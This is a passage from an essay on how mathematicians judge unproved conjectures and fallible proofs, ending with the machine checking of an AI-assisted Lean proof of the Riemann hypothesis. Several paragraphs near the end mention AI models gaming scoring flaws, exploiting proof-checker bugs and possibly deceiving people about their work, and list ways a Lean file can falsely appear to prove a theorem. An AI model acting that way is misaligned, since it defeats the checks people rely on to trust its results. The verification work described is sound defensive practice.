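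The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 somewhat weaken this argument. They refuted an assumption that people had believed largely because decades of work had turned up no faster algorithm. A reader who was sure that the searches were thorough should now be less sure.

Aaronson's structural arguments depend less on anyone's ingenuity. Computer scientists have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time are not in P. NP lies between P and that larger class, as does PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. At least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to exponential time must therefore add problems. Aaronson asks why, if some of these classes differ, they shouldn't all differ. This shifts the burden of proof a little, but a difference at any one step would be enough to explain the theorem. He also points out that every known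 fast algorithm exploits some special structure in its problem, and that nobody has a general technique that might work on all of NP.

The best evidence for the conjecture is how well it fits with other results. If P = NP, many other surprising things follow. For example, "no" answers to every problem in NP would have short certificates, as "yes" answers do, so whenever no route under 100 km exists, there would be a short proof of that. One's credence that P = NP should be no higher than one's credence in the least likely of these consequences. But a reader of Aaronson's list objected that the consequences are much less surprising than P = NP itself, so they hardly change how likely it is. They also can't be counted as independent improbabilities, since they would all follow from P = NP.

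Gowers quotes a later argument of Aaronson's that avoids this problem. Researchers have shown that thousands of problems are in P and that thousands are NP-complete. If a single problem had turned out to be both, P would equal NP, but none has. Aaronson calls the boundary between the two groups an "invisible fence". In one version of 3-SAT, for example, the aim is only to meet as many conditions as possible. If each condition involves three different switches, random settings meet 7/8 of the conditions on average, and a fast algorithm can guarantee that share. Johan Håstad proved that if a fast algorithm could guarantee any larger share, even just in cases where all the conditions can be met at once, P would equal NP. Researchers used quite different methods to design algorithms and to prove hardness, but both led to 7/8.

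The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 established many more thresholds of this kind. For a wide range of optimisation problems, a standard fast method achieves a certain quality of answer, and doing even slightly better is now known to be as hard as any problem in NP. Each result was another chance to find a fast algorithm for a task that is provably this hard, which would have shown that P = NP.

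Several of Aaronson's other arguments are about what life would be like if P equalled NP. He wrote that everyone who could follow an argument step by step would be Gauss. A reader pointed out that P might equal NP even if the algorithms were too slow to use, because a running time of n^1000 is still polynomial. Aaronson agreed that four of his ten arguments would apply just as well in that case. Those four are reasons to believe that NP-complete problems are hard in practice, which is a different claim from P ≠ NP.

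### Why confidence varies

Gowers reports that mathematicians are extremely confident in Goldbach's conjecture and almost as confident that P and NP differ, but noticeably less sure that no fast method exists for factoring large numbers. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for factoring or for any NP-complete problem, so failed attempts alone can't explain the difference in confidence.

Factoring has features that make the surprise discovery of a fast algorithm more likely. Yes-or-no questions about factors have short certificates for both answers, which is rare among hard problems. Known methods are much faster than trying every possible factor, and they use ideas that the statement of the problem doesn't suggest. In 2017 László Babai showed that a far faster algorithm than people had expected can decide whether two networks have the same structure, a problem whose status is similar to factoring's.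 Gowers treats this as evidence about factoring, because similar problems often behave alike.

His general explanation is that credence in a conjecture depends on whether there is likely to be a reason for it to be true or false. He proposes a "no-miracle" principle, according to which a surprising and natural mathematical statement will not be true unless something makes it true. People have computed π to 62.8 trillion digits, and every digit seems to occur equally often. If the digit 7 stopped appearing after that point, there would have to be a reason, and it is very hard to imagine one that would take effect only so late.

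Gowers contrasts this with e^(π√163), which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. It isn't a whole number, though someone who saw only the first twelve decimals, all nines, might reasonably conclude that it was. Number theory explains why it comes so close. Gowers finds it much harder to believe that a pattern would begin late in the digits of π than that one would end late, as the nines do here.

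The principle applies only to natural statements, since it is easy to invent a formula that fits the evidence so far but fails later. Gowers proposes ways to judge how natural a statement is, but the judgement still depends on experience. We can therefore ask how often experienced mathematicians have been right.

### How well mathematicians have guessed

In May 2010, Francisco Santos announced that a 1957 conjecture about high-dimensional shapes was false. Soon afterward, in *Guessing the Truth*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton collected confident guesses that had failed. One was Euler's 1769 conjecture that a fifth power is never the sum of four other fifth powers, which Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved in 1966 by finding that 27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5. Lipton chose these cases because they failed, so they don't show how often such guesses are wrong.

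One of them was not a failure after all. He listed the Unique Games Conjecture as unlikely to be true because researchers had just found a surprisingly fast algorithm for the problem it concerns, though he added that the result didn't rule the conjecture out. The conjecture turned out to be true, and the algorithm was compatible with it.

In several of the examples from computing, experts underestimated what algorithms can do. Most thought that programs with a very narrow kind of memory could not determine which of two symbols was more common in a string, and Lipton worked hard to prove it, but David Barrington showed that they can. Experts also underestimated the ability of programs with little memory to show that no path connects two points in a network. In 2026 they made the same kind of mistake about 3-SAT. This record gives some reason to be a little less confident that P and NP differ,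 since that is also a claim about what algorithms cannot do.

The results of 2026 provide a much larger sample. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems have recently become superhuman at solving open problems. The largest batch of solutions was the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. The other 294 include some general disproofs, so more than 78 statements were refuted.

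We can't infer how often mathematicians' conjectures are right from the share of refutations among a model's results unless we also know whether proofs or counterexamples are easier to find. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company released no data about which ones the model failed to solve. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 4,000 were conjectures and that the model proved 294 and refuted 78, so that nearly four fifths of those it settled were true. If 90% of all 4,000 are true, the model proved about 8% of the true ones and refuted about 20% of the false ones. If only 60% are true, it proved about 12% of the true ones and refuted about 5% of the false ones. Both scenarios produce exactly the same 294 proofs and 78 refutations.

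The count also leaves out how confident people were. Three of the October results described in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) surprised experts to very different degrees. Hardly anyone had doubted that L = BPL, which means that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory. Many specialists had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove it, never did. The third result answered a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, about whether a suitable source of yes-or-no answers could make any operation on a quantum computer fast. Most experts had expected that it could not, but the result showed that it can, and a count of proofs and refutations would record this simply as a proof.

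Some of the refuted statements had long been prominent. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. Under the conjecture, every function of a certain kind can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says that the possible examples are hard for people to check but not for machines. If so, earlier failures to find a counterexample were weaker evidence for the conjecture than they seemed, because people had checked only a small share of the possible examples.

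To measure how good these judgements are, one would need credences that experts wrote down before the answers were known. In 2023, Gowers put the chance that the Riemann hypothesis was true at 90% or more, while stressing that he was not an expert on it. Odlyzko, who had computed more of the relevant zeros than almost anyone, would not have been especially surprised by a large counterexample. The proof of November 2026 favours Gowers's estimate, but one result is not enough to tell whether the estimate was well judged or lucky. With a few hundred such forecasts, one could check whether about nine in ten of the statements that experts had rated at 90% turned out to be true.

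## What a proof adds when the people checking it make mistakes

A correct proof guarantees its conclusion if the axioms are true, which no amount of numerical evidence can do. But people have to judge whether a proof is correct, and they make mistakes. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume concluded from this that all mathematical knowledge comes down to probability.

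### Hume's regress

Hume granted that the rules of mathematics are infallible, but argued that people make mistakes when applying them. He observed that mathematicians are only fairly confident in a proof they have just found. Their confidence grows each time they go over it, grows more when their friends approve, and is greatest once scholars in general accept it.

Hume gave a good argument that even the simplest calculations carry some risk of error, though the risk in each may be tiny. A long sum consists of additions of two numbers. If every one of these additions were certain, the total would be certain too, yet nobody thinks that adding up a long column is free of risk.

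Hume then argued that the doubts never stop:

1. You find a proof and become confident in the theorem.
2. You remember that you have made mistakes before, so you lower your confidence.
3. Your estimate of how often you make mistakes is also a fallible judgement, so you lower your confidence again.
4. The same applies to that correction, and so on for ever. No finite quantity can survive an infinite number of reductions, so no confidence remains.

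Hume did not think anyone ends up in this state. He wrote that nature compels us to judge just as it compels us to breathe, and that the later doubts are too strained to affect us. He concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning.

The regress argument fails for two reasons. First, infinitely many reductions can still leave your confidence high. If the doubts multiply your confidence by 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999 and so on, it never falls below about 0.988. Second, doubt about your own reliability need not lower your confidence at all. If you think it equally likely that you are right 90% of the time and 98% of the time, you should expect to be right 94% of the time, the same as if you were certain that your reliability was 94%.

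Step 2 survives these objections. Anyone relying on a proof should allow for the chance that it contains an error. But a theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty, so

credence in the theorem = P(proof is sound) + P(theorem is true if the proof is unsound) × P(proof is unsound).

If a proof has a 90% chance of being sound, and the theorem would have an 80% chance of being true even if the proof were unsound, credence in the theorem should be 98%.

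### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody has good figures for either of these probabilities. The best-known count is in *Errors in Proofs*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. He went through 84 reviews of published papers written by the algebraist George Bergman, a careful reviewer. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews reported an error in a proof or a result, and that 11 of these reported a false result. The sample covers one reviewer and mostly one branch of algebra, and Lamport had to decide which mistakes were more than misprints.

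A much larger survey is less informative. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used language models to look for errors in tens of thousands of papers, and they flagged between 3.6% and 13.6%, depending on the field. But the paper gives the rate for category theory as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another. The system also faulted seven papers by Euler, and in four of these cases its own proof was also judged wrong.

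The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many anecdotes and finds that faulty proofs of true theorems seem much more common than false theorems. Olga Taussky-Todd, for example, spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

Recent work on the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, fits this pattern. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean. An AI audit found that in seven of the papers, the published theorem was false as written because an assumption was missing. Most of the omissions were trivial. One theorem has an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a size, and it fails when that size is 1 because the logarithm is then 0. By 2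 October 2026, people had submitted machine-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, with corrections where needed. These were mostly the theorems easiest to state in Lean, so they may not be typical of the journal.

False results can also do practical damage. The cryptographer Bernstein includes in a list of faulty proofs a 2004 proof that an encryption scheme was secure. The scheme became an international standard, and in 2018 two researchers published practical attacks on it.

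### Steps that support one another

If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a chain of 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) argue that mathematicians nevertheless become almost certain of long proofs because a proof is a network, with many routes from the axioms to the theorem. Suppose two independent routes lead to the same claim, each with ten steps and a 1% chance of error per step. Each route has about a 9.6% chance of containing an error, but the chance that both do is about 0.9%.

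They analysed 48 proofs written in the proof assistant Coq, including one of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They added four texts by human authors: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conic sections, Spinoza's *Ethics*, and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In each network, every claim has links to the claims it relies on. A simulated reader then forms beliefs as follows:

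1. At any moment the reader either believes or disbelieves each claim, with a mild initial bias towards belief.
2. The reader reconsiders the claims one at a time, and is more likely to believe a claim if they believe the claims linked to it. These include both the claims it follows from and the claims that follow from it, so a plausible conclusion can support the steps that led to it.
3. The strength of the links depends on how often the reader expects a single step to be wrong.
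4. The share of the time that the reader believes a claim counts as their credence in it.

Physicists use the same kind of model for magnets, where each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and order can appear suddenly. In the proof networks, belief jumps from doubt to near certainty once the error rate per step falls below roughly 10%. At an error rate of 1%, the average credence in the final theorem was above 0.99 for most of the Coq proofs. It was 0.989 for the four-colour theorem, whose network had 12,407 claims. At the same error rate, a single chain of that many steps would be error-free with a probability below 1 in 10^54. Wiles's proof reached 0.94 and Spinoza's *Ethics* 0.91.

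Viteri and DeDeo stress that their model describes how people come to believe a proof, and does not show that the belief is justified. A faulty proof with plausible consequences could produce the same sudden certainty. They did not have a similar collection of faulty proofs, so they could not test whether the networks of those proofs look different. The calculation for two routes also assumes that errors in one are independent of errors in the other, but a false claim that both rely on would undermine both.

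### A test that looks more reliable than a proof

If a proof can only make us highly confident that a claim is true, another kind of evidence might justify even greater confidence. The standard example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime.

Each round of the test picks a random number b below n and computes powers of b. If n is prime, b^(n−1) always leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n, so any other remainder proves that n is composite (has smaller factors). Some composite numbers pass this check for most choices of b, so the test also looks at smaller powers, halving the exponent while it is even. For example, 2^560 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 561, as it would if 561 were prime. But 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with 561. This could not happen if 561 were prime, so 2 is called a "witness" that 561 is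 composite.

A prime has no witnesses. Michael Rabin proved that if n is composite and greater than 4, at least three quarters of the numbers below n are witnesses. A composite number therefore has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing each round, and at most a 1 in 2^100 chance of passing 50 rounds.

This is the chance that a composite number passes. The chance that a number is composite, given that it passed, also depends on how likely it was to be composite beforehand. By Bayes' rule, each pass divides the odds that the number is composite by at least 4. Only about one in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime, so the odds that a random one is composite start at about 229 to 1.

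| Rounds passed | Chance that a composite number passes (at most) | Credence that n is composite, if it began at 0.5 (at most) | The same for a random 100-digit number (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 10^(-6) | 10^(-6) | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 8 × 10^(-31) | 8 × 10^(-31) | 2 × 10^(-28) |

A random 100-digit number that passes three rounds of the test could still be more likely composite than prime, even though three rounds catch at least 98% of composite numbers. After 50 rounds, the starting credence hardly matters unless it was extreme. For example, someone who made n by multiplying two large numbers should conclude that the program is faulty if it reports that n is prime.

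Nobody should be quite as confident as the bottom row suggests, because the program may contain a bug, the computer may malfunction, and the choices of b may not be random. Rabin's theorem also depends on a proof checked by people, who can make mistakes. But that proof is fairly short, and many proofs that mathematicians accept are far longer and harder to check.

### Why not accept the test as proof?

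The philosopher Don Fallis argued in a series of papers that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject such "probabilistic proofs", meaning no reason that has to do with finding out what is true. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, summarises how Fallis dealt with the obvious candidates:

- **Certainty.** People cannot be certain that a long proof contains no mistake.
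- **A higher degree of confidence.** The classification of finite simple groups took about 10,000 pages, which almost certainly contained some invalid steps, whereas more rounds can make the Miller–Rabin test as reliable as anyone likes.
- **Certainty provided that nobody has slipped up.** Published proofs leave out steps, so even a reader who makes no mistakes may have to take some of them on trust.
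- **Independence from experience.** Anyone who checks a long proof relies on memory and on what they have written down.

In *What is a Theorem?*, Jackson (2018) argued from consistency. Mathematicians accept that 2^43,112,609 − 1 is prime because of a computer calculation that no person will ever repeat by hand, so they already accept a small risk of machine error. Jackson asked why they should not accept an equally small risk from random choices. He also pointed out that passing the test is evidence that a proof *exists*. Rabin's theorem implies that n is prime if more than a quarter of the numbers below n are not witnesses, so anyone who kept testing different values of b would eventually have a proof.

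His argument assumes that only the strength of the evidence matters. Easwaran denied this. He proposed that acceptable proofs have a property that probabilistic ones lack, which he called transferability. A proof is transferable if a suitable expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Experts can judge each step of an ordinary proof for themselves, and can usually fill any gaps. But a reader who sees a list of 50 values of b that are not witnesses has to trust that the author chose them at random.

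For example, 561 is composite, but ten of the 560 positive integers below it, including 50, 101 and 103, are not witnesses to this. A dishonest author could list those ten and report that 561 had passed ten rounds. Every calculation in the report would be correct, yet a composite number has less than a one in a million chance of passing ten rounds with randomly chosen values. Publishing a standard list of test values in advance, such as one taken from the digits of π, would only partly solve the problem, because an author who needed only some prime from a large set could search the set for a composite number that passes.

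Fallis replied that the mathematical community's goals do matter, but that the goals transferability serves do not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs *completely*. There is a good case for this, because readers who doubt the author can rerun the test in moments with their own random numbers. As Easwaran objected, they would then have new evidence rather than the author's argument, but they would have no less reason to believe that n is prime. Transferability therefore more easily explains why a journal might prefer an ordinary proof than why it should never accept the test. Easwaran left open whether mathematicians *should* insist on transferability, since other sciences manage with experiments that readers can repeat.

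### Prime numbers and lottery tickets

In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Yacin Hamami argues that the test cannot give knowledge, however high the probability. If someone could know that n is prime because it passed, they could deduce, and thereby know, that any particular number they had not tried is not a witness, since a prime has no witnesses. He compares this to drawing balls from an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. After many white draws you can be almost certain that the next ball will not be black, but he thinks you do not *know* it, just as you do not know that your lottery ticket will lose.

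The argument requires that people know whatever they competently deduce from what they know, and that a claim about an untried number is like a claim about a lottery ticket. The second premise is doubtful. Paseau's answer to the lottery comparison applies here too, because the evidence depends on whether n is prime, and a composite n would almost certainly have failed the test. Hamami replies that the evidence still does not depend on whether the untried number is a witness. If it were, the tester would still believe that it was not.

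But this reply would also rule out much ordinary scientific knowledge. A chemist who has tested many samples of copper can deduce that an untested piece conducts electricity, and would believe this even if that piece were an exception. In any case, the argument concerns the word "know" and gives no reason to be less confident that n is prime.

### Errors that people can correct

In *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, Hamami accepts that the Miller–Rabin primality test can be more reliable than a given proof, but he argues that proof has a different advantage over time. If people can repair all the mistakes in a proof, enough rounds of checking and correction will turn it into a correct proof, which guarantees the theorem. More rounds of Miller–Rabin reduce the doubt about whether a number is prime but never remove it, unless the tester tries enough values to prove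 that it is.

This requires mathematicians to be competent, meaning that they would eventually find and correct every mistake. Hamami's evidence is that mathematicians rarely withdraw accepted theorems, and that most attempts to check well-known proofs by computer have succeeded. He also describes how quickly experts can find errors. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced a proof that the usual axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, and Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk each soon found the flaw from an outline of the proof.

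Counting withdrawn theorems is a poor way to estimate how many contain mistakes, because the count leaves out errors nobody has noticed. Some errors go unnoticed for decades. Josip Plemelj published a solution to one of Hilbert's problems in 1908 and still believed it was correct when he died in 1967. Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample to his result in 1989.

Hamami also concedes that mathematicians may never know for sure when a proof has become correct. The theorem then has a guarantee, but nobody can tell that it does, so their confidence still depends on how well people have checked the proof. Hume's second step therefore still applies. Hamami's argument is a better reason to keep looking for proofs than to trust a particular proof over a particular test.

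De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, argues that even an incorrect proof can justify belief. She uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts. Trained people must be able to follow the argument, somebody must have checked and accepted all its parts, and it must meet the standards of its field. On her account, people are mathematically justified in believing a theorem if they have a simil-proof of it, meaning they can produce the argument when asked and would give up any step they could not defend.

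In 1910, for example, Max Dehn published an argument for a lemma about three-dimensional spaces, and others used the lemma to prove many other results. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in the argument in 1929, and nobody proved the lemma until 1957. De Toffoli thinks it plausible that Dehn was justified in believing the lemma before 1929, because he had offered an argument that other people could examine, as Kneser eventually did.

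She contrasts this with an imaginary mathematician called Gianna, who forms mathematical beliefs by an extremely reliable method that nobody, including Gianna, can examine. Gianna may be right more often than any other mathematician, but when she is wrong, nobody can find the faulty step and repair it. De Toffoli concludes that Gianna's beliefs might be justified, but not *mathematically* justified. The same would apply to beliefs based on answers from a sealed device. Her account explains why mathematicians would keep looking for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture after the Crystal Ball had given its answer, but it gives no reason to distrust that answer.

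The account assumes that mathematical justification exists mainly so that people can correct one another's mistakes, which works only if they check. According to Bernstein, the Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky warned that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. He had experienced this himself. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* describes a result that he and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1990. Carlos Simpson published a paper in 1998 suggesting that it contained a mistake, but Voevodsky remained convinced it was right until 2013, when he confirmed that the main theorem was false.

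## Proofs too long for any person to read

People can find and repair the mistakes in a proof only if they can read it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced a proof of the four-colour theorem that nobody can follow from beginning to end. They showed that the smallest map to need a fifth colour, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. A computer then ran continuously for more than a month to confirm that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that nobody has since found a proof that people can check without a computer.

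### Whether running a program is an experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics partly empirical, meaning that it now depended on observation as well as reasoning. Since nobody could read and check the whole proof, he thought belief in the theorem relied on the extra premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. This is a claim about equipment, like the claim that a telescope is accurate, and only experience can support it.

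Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by comparing the computer with memory. Someone halfway through a proof may use a lemma they remember proving that morning without first testing their memory, and the finished proof contains no premise about how good their memory is. Burge called memory a "rational resource" and held that people may accept what such a resource presents as true unless they have a reason to doubt it. Trusting a thermometer goes beyond reasoning, so a thermometer is not a rational resource, but Burge thought Appel and Haken's program was one because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster. At any moment they could in principle have said which arrangement it was working on and how.

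Duede and Davey side with Burge, but they grant that people had to test the computer before they could treat it as doing this reasoning. Nobody has to test memory first, so the comparison is imperfect. They answer that the tests establish what kind of device the computer is and do not become premises of the proof. A supporter of Tymoczko could accept this and still object that everyone would drop their belief in the theorem if the tests turned out to be faulty. The dispute is mostly about how to classify the justification. A bug or a faulty chip is equally likely on both accounts, so neither supports a higher credence in the theorem.

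The distinction matters more when nobody understands how an answer came about. Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. If the genius had a long record of being right, other people would have inductive support for the genius's claims, as they would for the answers of a sealed device with the same record, but they would not share the genius's reasoning.

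Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that had learned from examples to judge cases like Appel and Haken's, had never made a mistake, and approved all 1,834. People would then have strong evidence for the theorem. But according to Duede and Davey, they would not have mathematical knowledge of it, because nobody could say what procedure the network had followed.

When people don't understand how an AI reached a result, they can sometimes check the result itself. Researchers used a language model to help find a "cap set", a collection of points with no three on a line, that had 512 points. The previous record was 496, and mathematicians could confirm that the new set qualified. If the output is a proof too long to read, Duede and Davey propose giving it to a second program that checks each step as a person would. People understand how the checker works, so on this account they can know a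 theorem even if nobody has read the proof or knows how the AI found it.

Burge's default trust applies only while there is no reason for doubt. By 2026 there was reason to doubt proofs from AI models, because the models sometimes got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring and had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Anyone who received a long proof from an AI therefore needed to know exactly what the checker had checked.

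### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians turned to machine checking before AI could write proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that equal spheres cannot be stacked more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales responded with a project to have a computer check every step, which ran from 2003 to 2014. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that other researchers finished a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

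In a proof assistant such as Lean, the work goes as follows:

1. The author writes the formal statement, which is the theorem in Lean's own language.
2. The author writes a proof, using shortcuts and automatic tools. A large part of the software expands this into a long series of elementary steps.
3. The kernel, a much smaller program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules.

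If the author makes a mistake, or the software expands a shortcut wrongly, the kernel should reject the result. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel, the axioms and their own reading of the formal statement, but not the author, who may be an AI. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that using one computer to check another's work is circular. But a kernel, unlike a language model, applies its rules literally, and people can inspect every line of it.

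A file can pass Lean's ordinary build without proving what it appears to prove. Sonny, a pseudonymous author, demonstrates this in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* with seven tiny files that all build successfully. One really proves that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Three of the misleading files change what the symbols or words mean. Their proofs are valid, so every kernel accepts them, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the change. Two others rely on an added axiom or on a placeholder where a proof should be, which a list of the axioms used reveals. The last gets Lean to skip the kernel, so someone has to run a kernel on it separately to detect the problem.

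On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. He recommended asking four questions about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI: whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that formal statement, and whether it could be exploiting a flaw in Lean. On 20 November, people had to answer these questions for the most famous open problem in mathematics.

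### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates on a plane. The function equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate, and if the conjecture is true, those differences are about as small as they could be.

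Levent Alpöge and Claude's 17 million lines of Lean prove both the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Alpöge had spent about six weeks on the problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

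RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets out the argument in three parts:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a fixed kind of bound throughout long ranges of numbers, and such ranges occur arbitrarily far out. Nearly all the difficulty is in this part.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would be incompatible with the bound, so there are none.
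3. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs any zero to the left of the line, apart from the negative even numbers, with one to the right. So there are none on the left either.

Alpöge published no version for people to read. His announcement mentions a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, and many news outlets repeated the figure. According to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), he said three days later that the number was a joke.

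### Which doubts the checks remove

The day after the announcement, the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. In their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they answered yes to the first three of Buzzard's four questions and no to the last. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a detailed log of the checks.

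Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without an error, which is evidence that the archive was complete and that no step had failed. Dozens of other people compiled the files too and got the same export, a 61.6-gigabyte file that lists every definition and every elementary step. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on a computer with no network connection matched the export byte for byte. A corrupted download, a faulty computer or one dishonest tester could not explain so many identical results.

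A successful build could still have proved the wrong theorem. Someone could hide an altered definition of the zeta function among 17 million lines, where no reader would find it. Volunteers therefore wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the five main theorems without proofs. Two independently written programs compared it with Alpöge's files, and both confirmed that his theorems match those in the challenge exactly. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were identical to the official copies, so nobody had changed the definitions there.

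The proof might also have assumed something that it needed to prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including any placeholder for a missing proof. For all five theorems, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and another is a form of the axiom of choice. The third guarantees that when objects are sorted into groups and each group is treated as a new object, members of the same group yield the same new object. Mathematicians use all three routinely in Lean, and none of them concerns primes.

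Lean's own kernel was another possible weak point. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), it had recently contained a bug that could have let a false proof through, and its developers fixed the bug within four hours of its discovery. Sutherland therefore gave the export to nanoda, a separate kernel written in a different programming language, which accepted it in just under 28 minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted all the files one by one, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on the number of steps. This gave the program more time without relaxing any rule.

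Proof checkers written by different people are unlikely to share a coding error. But their developers may misunderstand a difficult part of Lean's logic in the same way, and a flaw in the logic itself could cause every checker that follows it correctly to accept proofs of false statements. To address this problem, the checkers con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that they will never accept a proof of a false statement.

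Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) recalls that AI models had found a spate of bugs in proof checkers that year. Some people feared that a model asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead, though he had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. That summer he tried to build a checker that would justify each step separately in set theory, but it was too slow. With con-leche, one proof covers everything the program will ever accept. Con-leche checked the export in 3 minutes 15 seconds. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had stopped without a verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof.

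The guarantee assumes set theory, but for the Riemann hypothesis, set theory only needs to be consistent. Mathematicians have shown that the hypothesis is equivalent to a universal claim, so if it were false, set theory could prove it both true and false. The proof about con-leche could also contain a mistake that the program checking it missed. For a bug to lead to a wrong conclusion about the Riemann hypothesis this way, it would have had to let through two false proofs, one about con-leche and one of the hypothesis.

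The last of these doubts is that code in the proof files might tamper with a checker. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he isolated it from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The independent checkers therefore read only the export, which is inert data, so nothing in Alpöge's files could run during the check. Malicious code could have altered the export while Lean was producing it, but the altered file would still have passed only if it contained a valid proof of the statements in the challenge.

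Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026). All had passed by 21 November. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the model that had helped to find the proof. Anyone who suspects that Claude might deceive people about its own work has reason to give both sets of logs somewhat less weight. But Sutherland published the export and the commands, and the con-leche check takes under four minutes on a large computer, so a sceptic can repeat it without AI.

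### The unfinished runs and a shorter proof

Two of Sutherland's checks were still running on 22 November. One was a replay of the whole export through Lean's official kernel, and the other was a complete run of comparator, the standard tool for matching a proof to its challenge. The official kernel is much slower than nanoda or con-leche because it cannot divide its work among many processors. The joint statement of 21 November nevertheless lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Either somebody else had finished the full replay, or the statement refers to the kernel's check of the 175,187 separate files, each of which it had already accepted.

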